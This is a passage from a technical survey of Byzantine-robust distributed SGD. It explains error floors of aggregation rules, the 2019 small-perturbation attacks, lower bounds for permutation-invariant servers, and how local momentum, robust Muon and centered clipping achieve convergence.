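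The median can differ from the mean even when nobody lies. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of a skewed distribution with density $3/x^4$ for $x \ge 1$. Its mean is 1.5 and its median is about 1.26. The difference is 0.28 standard deviations, nearly as much as five liars cause under normal noise.

Karimireddy and colleagues also trained on an imbalanced version of MNIST, where half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. They shuffled the images and divided them among 16 honest users, who each computed gradients on one image at a time. Most gradients in a round came from the two most common classes. With the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum, the model learned only those two classes, which limited its accuracy to 75%. The trimmed mean did not have this limit. They expect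 median-like rules to be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, because the noise is then close to normally distributed.

### The error floor

The same problem affects every rule whose robustness we know only through $\kappa$, which bounds the squared error by a multiple of the honest variance. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analyse this case. Let $\bar g$ be the average of the honest gradients at $\theta$, and write the rule's output as $R = \bar g + e$. The honest gradients vary around their own average no more than they vary around the true gradient, so their expected variance is at most $\sigma^2$. By the definition of $\kappa$,

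$$\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2 \le \kappa\sigma^2.$$

Now insert $R$ into the smoothness inequality. Since $\bar g$ equals $\nabla Q(\theta)$ on average, the first-order term becomes

$$-\gamma\|\nabla Q(\theta)\|^2 - \gamma\langle \nabla Q(\theta), \mathbb{E}[e]\rangle.$$

The second part can work against the descent. At worst it adds $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla Q(\theta)\|^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\kappa\sigma^2$, which leaves

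$$\mathbb{E}[Q(\theta - \gamma R)] \le Q(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big(\|\nabla Q(\theta)\|^2 - \kappa\sigma^2\Big) + \frac{L}{2}\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|R\|^2.$$

The last term is negligible for a small learning rate. The inequality therefore guarantees progress only while the squared gradient is larger than $\kappa\sigma^2$. Adding up $T$ rounds gives, for small $\gamma$, approximately

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla Q(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{2\,(Q(\theta_1) - Q^*)}{\gamma T} + \frac{4L\gamma\sigma^2}{n-f} + \kappa\sigma^2.$$

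If the learning rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the first two terms go to zero as training gets longer. The third term remains as an error floor. An algorithm with this floor can't provide $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilience for every $\varepsilon > 0$ unless the noise goes away.

For the median with 25 users, the proven $\kappa$ is 7.1 for $f = 5$ and 87 for $f = 11$. The corresponding floors on the gradient norm, $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma$, are $2.7\sigma$ and $9.3\sigma$, around eight times the biases in the running example. Part of the gap may come from loose proofs, but $\kappa$ also has to cover the worst possible arrangement of honest vectors, which normal noise rarely produces. Even the smallest $\kappa$ possible for any rule would give floors of $0.58\sigma$ and $1.91\sigma$, more than the median's actual bias under normal noise.

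Ruan and colleagues show that no proof based on $\kappa$ alone can remove the floor. In the simplest case of their construction, there are no Byzantine users, and two honest users each report the true gradient plus or minus $\sigma$, with equal probability. When the two reports agree, the rule returns their common value, as it must. When they differ, it subtracts $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma$ from their average, which is the largest error $\kappa$ allows. The reports differ half the time, so the average error is $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma/2$. On a quadratic loss, training settles where the squared gradient is $\kappa\sigma^2/4$.

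The floor is thus tight up to a constant factor for the worst rule with a given $\kappa$. But nobody would choose that rule, and the construction doesn't show that the median or Krum ever does as badly.

### Proofs that needed the noise to vanish

Krum came with a convergence proof in 2017, which seems to conflict with all this. The explanation is in its assumptions. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's expected output points roughly along the true gradient, provided that

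$$\eta(n,f)\,\sigma < \|\nabla Q(\theta)\|,$$

where

$$\eta(n,f)^2 = 2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right).$$

For 25 users, $\eta$ is about 11 with $f = 5$ and 59 with $f = 11$, so the guarantee no longer applies once the gradient is smaller than 11 or 59 times the noise, respectively. A proof that training reaches a stationary point requires the guarantee to hold as the gradient shrinks to zero, so the noise must shrink to zero too.

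If a model fits every data point exactly, the gradient on each point is zero, so the gradients don't vary between points. But for the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, the gradient is $\theta - x$, so at every $\theta$, including the minimum, its variance equals the variance of the data.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that users can meet the condition "to a certain extent" by averaging over batches. Let $\sigma$ be the noise of a single data point. For the guarantee to hold down to a gradient of length $0.1\sigma$, each user has to average about 12,700 points per round if $f = 5$, and about 344,000 if $f = 11$. For any fixed batch size, the condition fails once the gradient is small enough.

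Farhadkhani and colleagues call this assumption vanishing variance and say the proof for Bulyan also relies on it. Other early proofs required the noise to follow a particular kind of distribution or never to exceed a fixed size, which excludes even normally distributed noise.

### Two attacks from 2019

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) drew attention to the gap between these proofs and ordinary training. According to the paper, earlier attacks and defences had all assumed that an attacker must change at least one parameter by a large amount. This assumption had some basis, because SGD copes well with small random errors and sometimes converges better with them. Unlike random errors, though, an attacker's small errors can all push in the same direction.

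Baruch and colleagues therefore make small, consistent changes to many parameters, staying within the range that honest vectors cover. The defences they consider, including Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, are applied to each round separately. The change in any one round does not stand out, but the effects accumulate over rounds.

This attack is easier when all users draw data from the same distribution, because corrupted users can use their own data to estimate how widely the honest vectors scatter, without seeing any of them. Baruch and colleagues also use the room left by sampling noise to install backdoors, which make the model give a chosen answer on chosen inputs while it works normally on the rest. A server that checks only overall accuracy may not notice a backdoor.

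The other attack comes from *Fall of Empires*, by Xie and colleagues. Karimireddy and colleagues treat the two attacks as variants of one idea, which they call inner-product manipulation. The attacker tries to make $\langle\nabla Q(\theta), R\rangle$ negative, so that the loss rises. This takes a large error when the gradient is large compared with the noise, but near a stationary point, an error smaller than the normal disagreement between honest users is enough. Krum's condition also fails near a stationary point, so the attacks don't contradict Krum's proof but show what can go wrong where it doesn't apply. Farhadkhani and colleagues say that training often violates such assumptions in practice.

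### Why a server that ignores senders can't do better

A better rule for a single round can lower the error floor but not remove it. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for every *permutation-invariant* algorithm, meaning one whose output stays the same if someone reshuffles the users' names separately in each round. An algorithm that applies a median, a trimmed mean, Krum or Bulyan to each round's gradients has this property, as does one that stores its own past updates but not which user sent which gradient.

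The proof compares two scenarios, like the argument that no rule works when half the users lie, but this proof also applies when fewer than half lie. Let $p = f/(6n)$.

In the first world, every user is honest and the loss is $\frac{\mu}{2}\theta^2 - \sigma\sqrt{p}\,\theta$, where $\mu$ is its curvature. Each user reports the gradient $\mu\theta - \sigma/\sqrt{p}$ with probability $p$ and $\mu\theta$ otherwise. The mean of these reports is the true gradient, $\mu\theta - \sigma\sqrt{p}$, and their variance is at most $\sigma^2$.

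In the second world, the loss is $\frac{\mu}{2}\theta^2$ and every honest user reports exactly $\mu\theta$. The Byzantine users imitate the rare reports of the first world by sending $\mu\theta - \sigma/\sqrt{p}$ in each round as often as that value would have come up there by chance.

The server receives the same collection of numbers in both worlds, but it should use the rare reports in the first, where they contain real information about the slope, and discard them in the second. The true gradients differ by $\sigma\sqrt{p}$ at every $\theta$, so wherever the server stops, the squared gradient is at least $p\sigma^2/4 = f\sigma^2/(24n)$ in one of the worlds. Karimireddy and colleagues state the result as a gap in the loss of order $(f/n)\,\sigma^2/\mu$, which grows without limit as the loss gets flatter.

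The imitation works only if the rare reports never outnumber the Byzantine users. There are $f/6$ rare reports per round on average, but over a long run some rounds will have many more by chance. The theorem therefore requires $f \ge 4(1 + \log t)$ for $t$ rounds, which means at least 32 Byzantine users for 1,000 rounds. It doesn't cover the example with 25 users, although the median has an error floor there as well.

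This bound applies to every permutation-invariant algorithm, but it can be much lower than $\kappa\sigma^2$. With 11 Byzantine users out of 25, $f/n$ is 0.44, while the smallest possible $\kappa$ is 3.67. When honest users have only a thin majority, the two lower bounds don't determine how low the floor could be for the best such algorithm.

The two worlds differ in who sends the rare values, which come from different users each time in the first world and always from the same $f$ users in the second. A server that can link each user's reports across rounds therefore has evidence that no single round provides. This works only if the Byzantine users stay the same. If a different group could lie in every round, the lower bound would apply to all algorithms. The same problem arises if one participant can pose as several or return under a new identity, which is why Karimireddy and colleagues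 suggest registering all participants before training starts.

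## Local momentum and the convergence guarantee for any honest majority

Each user can send the server a running average of its past gradients, called local momentum, instead of its latest gradient. This lets the server benefit from each user's history without keeping records itself. The average contains less sampling noise than a single gradient, so honest users' messages are closer together and Byzantine users have less room to bias the result.

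Farhadkhani and colleagues credit El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault with the first experiments, published in 2021, in which local momentum helped robust rules against the two attacks from 2019. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a convergence guarantee for one rule, but only if fewer than one user in 9.7 is Byzantine and the server knows the gradient noise. Farhadkhani and colleagues extended the guarantee to every $f < n/2$ and to any rule with a finite coefficient $\lambda$. They call their framework RESAM, short for "resilient averaging of momentums".

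### The algorithm

Before training, the server chooses starting parameters $\theta_1$, the number of rounds $T$, the learning rates $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_T$, a deterministic robust rule $F$ and a momentum coefficient $\beta$ between 0 and 1. It sends $\beta$ to all users, and every honest user $i$ sets $m_0^{(i)} = 0$. Round $t$ then has four steps:

1. The server broadcasts $\theta_t$.
2. Each honest user computes a stochastic gradient $g_t^{(i)}$ at $\theta_t$ and updates its momentum, $m_t^{(i)} = \beta\, m_{t-1}^{(i)} + (1-\beta)\, g_t^{(i)}$.
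3. Each honest user sends $m_t^{(i)}$. A Byzantine user sends any vector it likes, whether or not it is consistent with what it sent before.
4. The server computes $R_t = F(m_t^{(1)}, \dots, m_t^{(n)})$ and sets $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma_t R_t$.

After the last round, the server returns one of $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ at random. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary robust SGD. With any other value, each user stores one extra vector but computes no additional gradients and sends messages of the same length.

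Writing out the recursion shows what a user actually sends:

$$m_t^{(i)} = (1-\beta)\sum_{s=1}^{t}\beta^{\,t-s} g_s^{(i)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the latest gradient has weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one from ten rounds ago about 0.035. With $\beta = 0.99$, the weights fall so slowly that the last 100 gradients make up only 63% of the total weight.

### How much noise momentum removes

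Suppose for a moment that the parameters stay fixed. Each gradient is then the same true gradient plus fresh, independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the variance of the momentum is

$$(1-\beta)^2\sigma^2\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\beta^{2k} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\big(1-\beta^{2t}\big).$$

The last factor soon approaches 1, which leaves $\sigma^2(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$. This is about 5% of $\sigma^2$ for $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.5% for $\beta = 0.99$. Without momentum, a user would need batches 19 or 199 times as large for the same noise reduction.

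In the earlier example with the median of 25 reports, the bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the honest reports, so momentum reduces it by the square root of the variance factor:

| $\beta$ | Variance of an honest report | Bias with 5 liars | Bias with 11 liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\sigma^2$ | $0.31\sigma$ | $1.21\sigma$ |
| 0.9 | $0.053\sigma^2$ | $0.071\sigma$ | $0.28\sigma$ |
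| 0.99 | $0.0050\sigma^2$ | $0.022\sigma$ | $0.086\sigma$ |
| 0.999 | $0.00050\sigma^2$ | $0.0069\sigma$ | $0.027\sigma$ |

On a quadratic loss with eleven liars, training stalls at a squared gradient of $1.46\sigma^2$ without momentum and at about $0.007\sigma^2$ with $\beta = 0.99$. With five liars, momentum reduces the bias accumulated over 100 rounds from $31\sigma$ to $2.2\sigma$, which is about as large as the random error of plain averaging over the same period.

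Even without an attack, the median ignored the rare classes in the imbalanced version of MNIST. Momentum helps here too, because with $\beta = 0.99$ each user's report mixes the gradients of hundreds of images, including some from the rare classes.

### Why the server can't do this averaging itself

Many ordinary training programs apply momentum at the server, to the combined gradient. If the server averages the users' vectors, the users can apply momentum instead without changing the result, because the average of their momentums equals the momentum of the average gradient. If the server takes a median, the result depends on whether momentum is applied before or after the median.

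Suppose the server takes the median of the raw gradients in each round and then averages the medians over time. With five Byzantine users, each median is too low by $0.31\sigma$ on average. Averaging over more rounds reduces the random fluctuations but not this bias. If the users instead average their own gradients over time first, the honest reports are close together before the Byzantine users can influence the median.

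This agrees with the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues for permutation-invariant algorithms. Training with momentum at the server is permutation-invariant, but training with local momentum isn't, because each message depends on the sender's own earlier gradients.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, analyse a server-side version. Their users send plain stochastic gradients, the server applies a robust rule to get $R_t$, and it then updates

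$$z_{t+1} = \beta z_t + R_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\,(\beta z_{t+1} + R_t).$$

Nesterov's momentum differs from ordinary "heavy-ball" momentum in the second formula, which gives extra weight to the newest $R_t$. Since the past outputs add up without a factor of $1-\beta$, the server in effect takes steps $1/(1-\beta)$ times as long. For $\beta = 0.9$, the convergence bound has a starting-point term ten times smaller and a noise term 172 times larger than without momentum at the same learning rate.

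Xu and colleagues state that this kind of momentum can't lower the error floor set by the aggregation rule. Their main theorem assumes that the rule's expected output always has a large enough component along the true gradient. This assumption can fail near a stationary point, as it can in the original proof for Krum. A relaxed version of the theorem, for rules with a coefficient $\kappa$, drops the assumption but adds a term. When the distributions are identical, this term is $2\kappa\sigma^2$, and neither $\beta$ nor more training reduces it.

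There are still practical reasons to put momentum at the server. Devices that join only some rounds don't have to store anything between them, and training may need fewer rounds. Xu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 users who had identical data distributions, using Krum to aggregate gradients. In the hardest case, 30% of the users sent the negated average of the honest gradients. Neither robust SGD without momentum nor robust SGD with heavy-ball momentum at the server reached 52% accuracy within 6,000 rounds. Local momentum reached it after about 3,600 rounds and server-side Nesterov momentum after about 2,340. Each method had its own tuned learning rate and $\beta$, so the difference may not come from where the momentum was applied. The time to reach 52% accuracy also measures speed early in training rather than the error floor, which matters at the end.

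### The convergence theorem

The theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues needs only the standard assumptions that the population loss $Q$ is $L$-smooth with minimum $Q^*$ and that honest gradients have independent noise with mean zero and variance at most $\sigma^2$. The noise may otherwise have any distribution, but it must be new in each round, which requires an unlimited supply of fresh data.

Let $F$ have coefficient $\lambda$, and define

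$$a_0 = 4\Big(2\,(Q(\theta_1) - Q^*) + \tfrac{1}{8L}\|\nabla Q(\theta_1)\|^2\Big), \qquad a_1 = 6912L, \qquad a_2 = 288L.$$

The server uses the same learning rate in every round and ties the momentum coefficient to it:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}\sqrt{\frac{a_0\,(n-f)}{a_1\lambda^2(n-f)^2 + a_2}}, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{1 - 24\gamma L}.$$

If $T \ge \dfrac{a_0 L}{12\,\sigma^2\lambda^2(n-f)}$, which ensures that $24\gamma L$ is below 1, then

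$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla Q(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le 2\sqrt{\Big(a_1\lambda^2(n-f) + \frac{a_2}{n-f}\Big)\frac{a_0\sigma^2}{T}} \;+\; \frac{a_2\sigma}{n-f}\sqrt{\frac{a_0\,(n-f)}{a_1\lambda^2(n-f)^2 + a_2}}\;\frac{1}{T^{3/2}}.$$

(The published statement omits the square on $n-f$ in the last denominator, but the proof has it.) The second term soon becomes negligible. Leaving out constants, the algorithm is $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilient with

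$$\varepsilon = O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Big(\frac{1}{n-f} + \lambda^2(n-f)\Big)}\right).$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $T$ grows. For every $f < n/2$, some rules have a finite $\lambda$, including MDA, the trimmed mean, Krum* and both medians. The server can therefore achieve any $\varepsilon > 0$ by choosing one of these rules and a large enough $T$. Since the two-worlds argument rules out any guarantee for $f \ge n/2$, the algorithm is optimally resilient.

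The momentum coefficient $\beta$ has to change with the target $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ requires four times as many rounds, half the learning rate and a $\beta$ about twice as close to 1. If the server trained for longer but kept $\beta$ at 0.99, the squared gradient would still have an error floor, about 200 times lower than without momentum.

Farhadkhani and colleagues mention that their algorithm could in theory get stuck at a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Some earlier algorithms provably avoid saddle points even with Byzantine users, but they rely on stronger assumptions about the noise.

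Ruan and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, $\|\nabla Q(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,(Q(\theta) - Q^*)$ for some $\mu > 0$. Under this condition every stationary point is a global minimum, even if the loss isn't convex. The server keeps the learning rate constant for the first half of training, then lowers it in proportion to $1/t$ and raises $\beta$ to match. With identical distributions, the expected loss at the last round exceeds the minimum by an amount of order $(1+\kappa)\sigma^2/T$, plus a term that vanishes exponentially. The server can therefore return its final parameters instead of those from a randomly chosen round.

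### How the proof balances agreement against delay

Momentum has a cost that the calculation with fixed parameters hides. During training, the parameters move, so an average of past gradients partly describes places that the model has already left. Let $\bar m_t$ be the average momentum of $n-f$ honest users. The server's step then differs from the true gradient by two errors,

$$R_t - \nabla Q(\theta_t) = \underbrace{(R_t - \bar m_t)}_{\xi_t} + \underbrace{(\bar m_t - \nabla Q(\theta_t))}_{\delta_t},$$

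where $\xi_t$ is the error of the aggregation rule and $\delta_t$ is the lag of the honest average behind the true gradient.

*The aggregation error* depends on how far apart the honest momentums are. If $\bar g_t$ is the average honest gradient, then

$$m_t^{(i)} - \bar m_t = \beta\,\big(m_{t-1}^{(i)} - \bar m_{t-1}\big) + (1-\beta)\big(g_t^{(i)} - \bar g_t\big).$$

All honest users compute their gradients at the same $\theta_t$ and draw data from the same distribution, so the true gradient cancels in the last bracket and only noise remains. This holds for any $\theta_t$, even one that Byzantine users have influenced. It would fail if honest users had different distributions, because their gradients would differ by more than noise.

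Since the new noise has mean zero whatever happened before, the squares simply add up. Apart from a start-up term that decays like $\beta^{2t}$, the proof gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|m_t^{(i)} - \bar m_t\|^2 \le 2\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{n-f}\Big)\sigma^2.$$

This is the same variance factor as before, now for moving parameters and with a looser constant. By the definition of $\lambda$, the expected squared aggregation error is at most $8\lambda^2(n-f+1)\,\sigma^2(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, apart from a start-up term.

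*The lag* follows a recursion of its own:

$$\delta_t = \beta\,\delta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\big(\bar g_t - \nabla Q(\theta_t)\big) + \beta\big(\nabla Q(\theta_{t-1}) - \nabla Q(\theta_t)\big).$$

The last bracket is the change in the true gradient since the previous round. If the gradient changed by the same amount every round, the lag would settle at $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times that amount, which is 9 rounds of change for $\beta = 0.9$ and 99 for $\beta = 0.99$. A larger $\beta$ therefore reduces the aggregation error but increases the lag.

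A small learning rate resolves the conflict because it makes the parameters move slowly. With $1-\beta^2 = 24\gamma L$ and $\beta$ close to 1, the momentum averages gradients over roughly the last $1/(12\gamma L)$ rounds. If the server's steps have length $\gamma\|R\|$, the parameters move at most about $\|R\|/(12L)$ over these rounds, and by smoothness the gradient changes by at most about $\|R\|/12$. The learning rate cancels out of this bound, so as $\gamma$ shrinks, the users can average over more rounds while this change stays a small fraction of $\|R\|$.

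To make this precise, the proof needs a quantity that falls reliably. The loss alone won't do, since it can rise in a round when the lag is large. Farhadkhani and colleagues use a Lyapunov function, which adds a penalty for the lag to the loss:

$$V_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[2Q(\theta_t) + \frac{1}{8L}\|\delta_t\|^2\Big].$$

The smoothness inequality shows that a lag of $\delta_t$ can add up to $2\gamma(1+2\gamma L)\|\delta_t\|^2$ to $2Q$ in one round. But the penalty for old lag also shrinks in that round, because the recursion multiplies $\delta_t$ by $\beta$. In total, the coefficient of $\mathbb{E}\|\delta_t\|^2$ in $V_{t+1} - V_t$ is at most

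$$-\frac{1-\beta^2}{8L} + 3\gamma,$$

which is zero exactly when $1 - \beta^2 = 24\gamma L$. This explains the theorem's choice of $\beta$. With the lag out of the way,

$$V_{t+1} - V_t \le -\frac{\gamma}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla Q(\theta_t)\|^2 + 3\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\|\xi_t\|^2 + \frac{(1-\beta)^2\sigma^2}{8L(n-f)}.$$

The choice of $\beta$ also makes $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ at most $24\gamma L$. Inserting the bound on the aggregation error and adding up all rounds gives

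$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla Q(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{a_0}{\gamma T} + \gamma\sigma^2\Big(a_1\lambda^2(n-f) + \frac{a_2}{n-f}\Big) + \frac{a_2\sigma^2}{n-f}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{T}.$$

Without momentum, the corresponding bound contained the term $\kappa\sigma^2$, which no learning rate could reduce. Here every noise term has a factor of $\gamma$, so there is no error floor. The theorem's learning rate makes the first two terms equal. All momentums start at zero, so the honest average lags by nearly the whole gradient in the first round, which is why the initial gradient appears in $a_0$.

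### The price compared with training among honest users

The squared gradient falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as for SGD without Byzantine users, but the constants are much larger. With 25 users, $f = 5$ and MDA, the theorem requires up to about $1.2$ million times $L\,(Q(\theta_1) - Q^*)\,\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. The usual calculation for plain averaging over 25 honest users gives 0.32 times the same quantity. Replacing $1/n$ with $1/(n-f) + \lambda^2(n-f)$ accounts for a factor of about 126, and the rest comes from loose constants such as 6912. The theorem proves that training succeeds after enough rounds, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many rounds are needed in practice.

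The term $\lambda^2(n-f)$ determines how the bound varies between rules, since the required number of rounds is almost proportional to it. For 25 users and at least 80 parameters, it has these values:

| Rule | $f = 5$ | $f = 11$ |
|---|---|---|
| MDA | 5 | 35 |
| Geometric median | 83 | 96 |
| Krum* | 93 | 140 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 100 | 484 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 625 | 625 |

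By this measure, the coordinate-wise median needs 125 times as many rounds as MDA when $f = 5$. But the table's figures are loose because the proven values of $\lambda$ are loose, and the factor $n-f$ makes them looser. The largest disagreement among many users is hard to bound from the variance alone, so the proof replaces it with a sum over all of them. As a result, the bound gets worse as the number of users grows, even if the Byzantine share stays at 20%. For MDA, the term rises from 5 with 25 users to 50 with 250.

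An analysis based on $\kappa$ avoids this because it works with the variance directly. For identical distributions, Ruan and colleagues obtain a bound of order

$$\frac{Q(\theta_1) - Q^* + (1+\kappa)\sigma^2}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

For the trimmed mean and the medians, the proven $\kappa$ depends only on the Byzantine share, so this bound doesn't get worse as users join, but it doesn't improve either, because the 1 in $1+\kappa$ stays the same. Plain averaging benefits from more honest users, and Farhadkhani and colleagues say that MDA and the trimmed mean match its rate of $\sigma/\sqrt{nT}$ when very few users are Byzantine. For MDA, this follows from their bound if $f$ stays fixed while $n$ grows. For the trimmed mean, it follows only if the model has few parameters compared with the number of users. Otherwise $\lambda^2(n-f)$ equals $4f^2$, which doesn't shrink as honest users join.

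### What the server has to know in advance

Some aggregation rules require the server to know $f$, but setting the theorem's learning rate requires much more information. Its formula contains the gradient noise $\sigma$, the smoothness constant $L$, the initial gradient and the gap between the initial loss and the minimum loss, which is unknown before training.

Most of this knowledge only improves the constants. The summed bound in the proof holds for every learning rate below $1/(24L)$, provided that $\beta = \sqrt{1-24\gamma L}$. The server can therefore set $\gamma = c/\sqrt{T}$ for any constant $c$ below $1/(24L)$, and the squared gradient still falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Ruan and colleagues use this kind of schedule, with $\gamma = \gamma_0/\sqrt{T}$, $\gamma_0 \le 1/(32L)$ and $\beta = 1 - 32\gamma L$. With such a schedule, the server needs only $T$ and an upper estimate of $L$, plus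 whatever the rule requires. Overestimating $L$ slows training but doesn't invalidate the proof.

Even $L$ is hard to determine for a neural network, and the prescribed learning rates are small. Setting $\beta = 0.99$ in the formula of Farhadkhani and colleagues requires a learning rate of about $1/(1200L)$, while gradient descent without noise can use $1/L$. In their experiments, they fixed the learning rate for each dataset and tried six values of $\beta$ instead of following the formula.

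### Normalized steps and Muon

Local momentum also works when the server doesn't take a plain gradient step. In normalized SGD, the server divides the aggregated momentum by its length, so every step has the same size and Byzantine users can affect only the direction. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) cites two earlier analyses of this combination. Yang and colleagues proved convergence for identical distributions in 2024. Bolatov and colleagues extended the analysis in 2026 to users with different distributions and to losses whose smoothness may vary with the size of the gradient.

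Malinovsky and colleagues treat normalization as one case of a more general step. The server looks for the point within a distance $\eta$ of the current parameters where the linear approximation of the loss is lowest:

$$\theta_{t+1} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\;\big\{\langle R_t, \theta\rangle : \|\theta - \theta_t\| \le \eta\big\}.$$

If the norm is Euclidean length, this gives normalized SGD. Muon, a 2024 optimizer that has done well in training large language models, instead uses the operator norm, which measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector. For a weight matrix whose aggregated momentum has singular value decomposition $R = U\Sigma V^\top$, the server moves along $-UV^\top$. This step keeps the directions in $R$ but gives them all the same strength. In practice, the server approximates $UV^\top$ with five rounds of an iteration that takes less compute than the full decomposition.

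In the Byzantine-robust version, each user updates its local momentum, and the server applies a robust rule to the momentums, then computes the Muon step. Malinovsky and colleagues prove convergence for non-convex losses without assuming identical distributions. Their bound includes an error floor caused by differences between the honest users' distributions, which are zero when the distributions are identical. For star-convex losses, a somewhat wider class than convex losses, they prove fast convergence, but only to a neighbourhood of the minimum. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the sampling noise and the Byzantine users.

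The new norm makes aggregation errors harder to control because the proof measures them in the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the nuclear norm can be up to 32 times the Euclidean norm. The proof also requires a rule whose expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the average distance between honest vectors. In general, this multiple can't be less than one half. Suppose 19 honest users send 0, one honest user sends 1, and the rule returns 0 because the outlier might be Byzantine. The honest average is 0.05 and the average distance between two honest users is 0.1, so the error is half that distance. For such a rule, the bound on the aggregation error doesn't go to zero as Byzantine users become rarer, unlike the trimmed mean's $\kappa$.

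Malinovsky and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 38 million parameters. Under attack, the Muon configuration did better on both tasks than those using SGD or normalized SGD. Muon often trains faster than SGD even without attacks, so this alone doesn't show that its steps are more robust. In a closer comparison, they used the same partly trained models to start Muon and a version that normalizes each block of parameters separately. Muon again had the higher accuracy under attack.

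## Filters that use each user's history, and variance reduction

Combining local momentum with a median or a similar rule is one way to reach a small gradient. Other methods clip the momentums, have the server keep a record of each user, or occasionally go through a whole local dataset to remove the sampling noise.

### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combine local momentum with a rule of their own, *centered clipping*. The server starts from a guess $v_0$ for the honest average and repeats the step

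$$v_{l+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(v_l + \mathrm{clip}_\tau(x_i - v_l)\big), \qquad \mathrm{clip}_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } \|u\| \le \tau,\\ \tau u/\|u\| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The server leaves a vector unchanged if it is within distance $\tau$ of the guess, and otherwise moves it straight towards the guess until it is at distance $\tau$. The $f$ Byzantine users can therefore push the result by at most $f\tau/n$ in one step. By default, the server uses the previous round's output as its guess and takes a single step, which takes about as much computation as averaging.

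In the earlier example, three honest users send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and two Byzantine users send 100. With a guess of 1.0 and $\tau = 0.2$, the server returns 1.08. It would return the same number if the Byzantine users had sent 1.24.

The server chooses the radius $\tau$ to balance bias against the influence of Byzantine users. Let $\rho^2$ bound the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, and suppose the guess is about as close to the honest vectors. A small radius clips honest vectors, which biases the average by up to about $\rho^2/\tau$. A large radius lets Byzantine users shift the average by up to $f\tau/n$. These two errors are equal at $\tau = \rho\sqrt{n/f}$, where the squared error is of order $(f/n)\rho^2$. To set this radius, the server has to know the noise level and the share of Byzantine users.

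A fixed radius would also waste the benefit of momentum. If all three honest users sent exactly 1.0 and the Byzantine users sent 1.2, the server would still return 1.08 with $\tau = 0.2$, so the radius has to shrink along with the noise. In practice the exact value may matter less, since Karimireddy and colleagues got good accuracy on CIFAR-10 with radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000.

Their theorem requires $f/n \le 0.1$ and gives, after $l$ steps,

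$$\mathbb{E}\|v_l - \bar x\|^2 \le 3\Big(9.7\,\frac{f}{n}\Big)^{l}\,\mathbb{E}\|v_0 - \bar x\|^2 + 4000\,\frac{f}{n}\,\rho^2,$$

where $\bar x$ is the honest average. The error of the initial guess dies out only if $9.7 f/n$ is below 1, so with 25 users the proof covers at most two Byzantine ones. Part of this limit comes from a technicality. The proof needs a guess that is independent of the vectors in the last step, so the server finds the guess with a random two thirds of the users and takes the last step with the others. The Byzantine share among the two thirds can be 1.5 times the overall share, which turns a factor of 6.45 into 9.7. Karimireddy and colleagues expect similar guarantees without the split and see room to move the limit closer to one half.

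The limit belongs to centered clipping and not to momentum. They prove that any rule with expected squared error at most $c\,(f/n)\,\rho^2$, used with local momentum, achieves

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}\|\nabla Q(\theta_t)\|^2 \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\Big(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{cf}{n}\Big)}$$

up to constants. Unlike the RESAM bound, this one does not get worse as users join at a fixed Byzantine share. But the proven $c$ for centered clipping is 4000, and with two Byzantine users among 25 that raises the required number of rounds at least 8,000-fold compared with no Byzantine users. They did not try to optimise this constant.

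### Adding up each user's gradients

Since random errors mostly cancel over many rounds and a constant bias doesn't, the server can also look for bias directly. In 2018, Alistarh and colleagues used this difference to build a filter for convex losses.

For each user, the server keeps the sum

$$B_t^{(i)} = \sum_{s=1}^{t} g_s^{(i)}.$$

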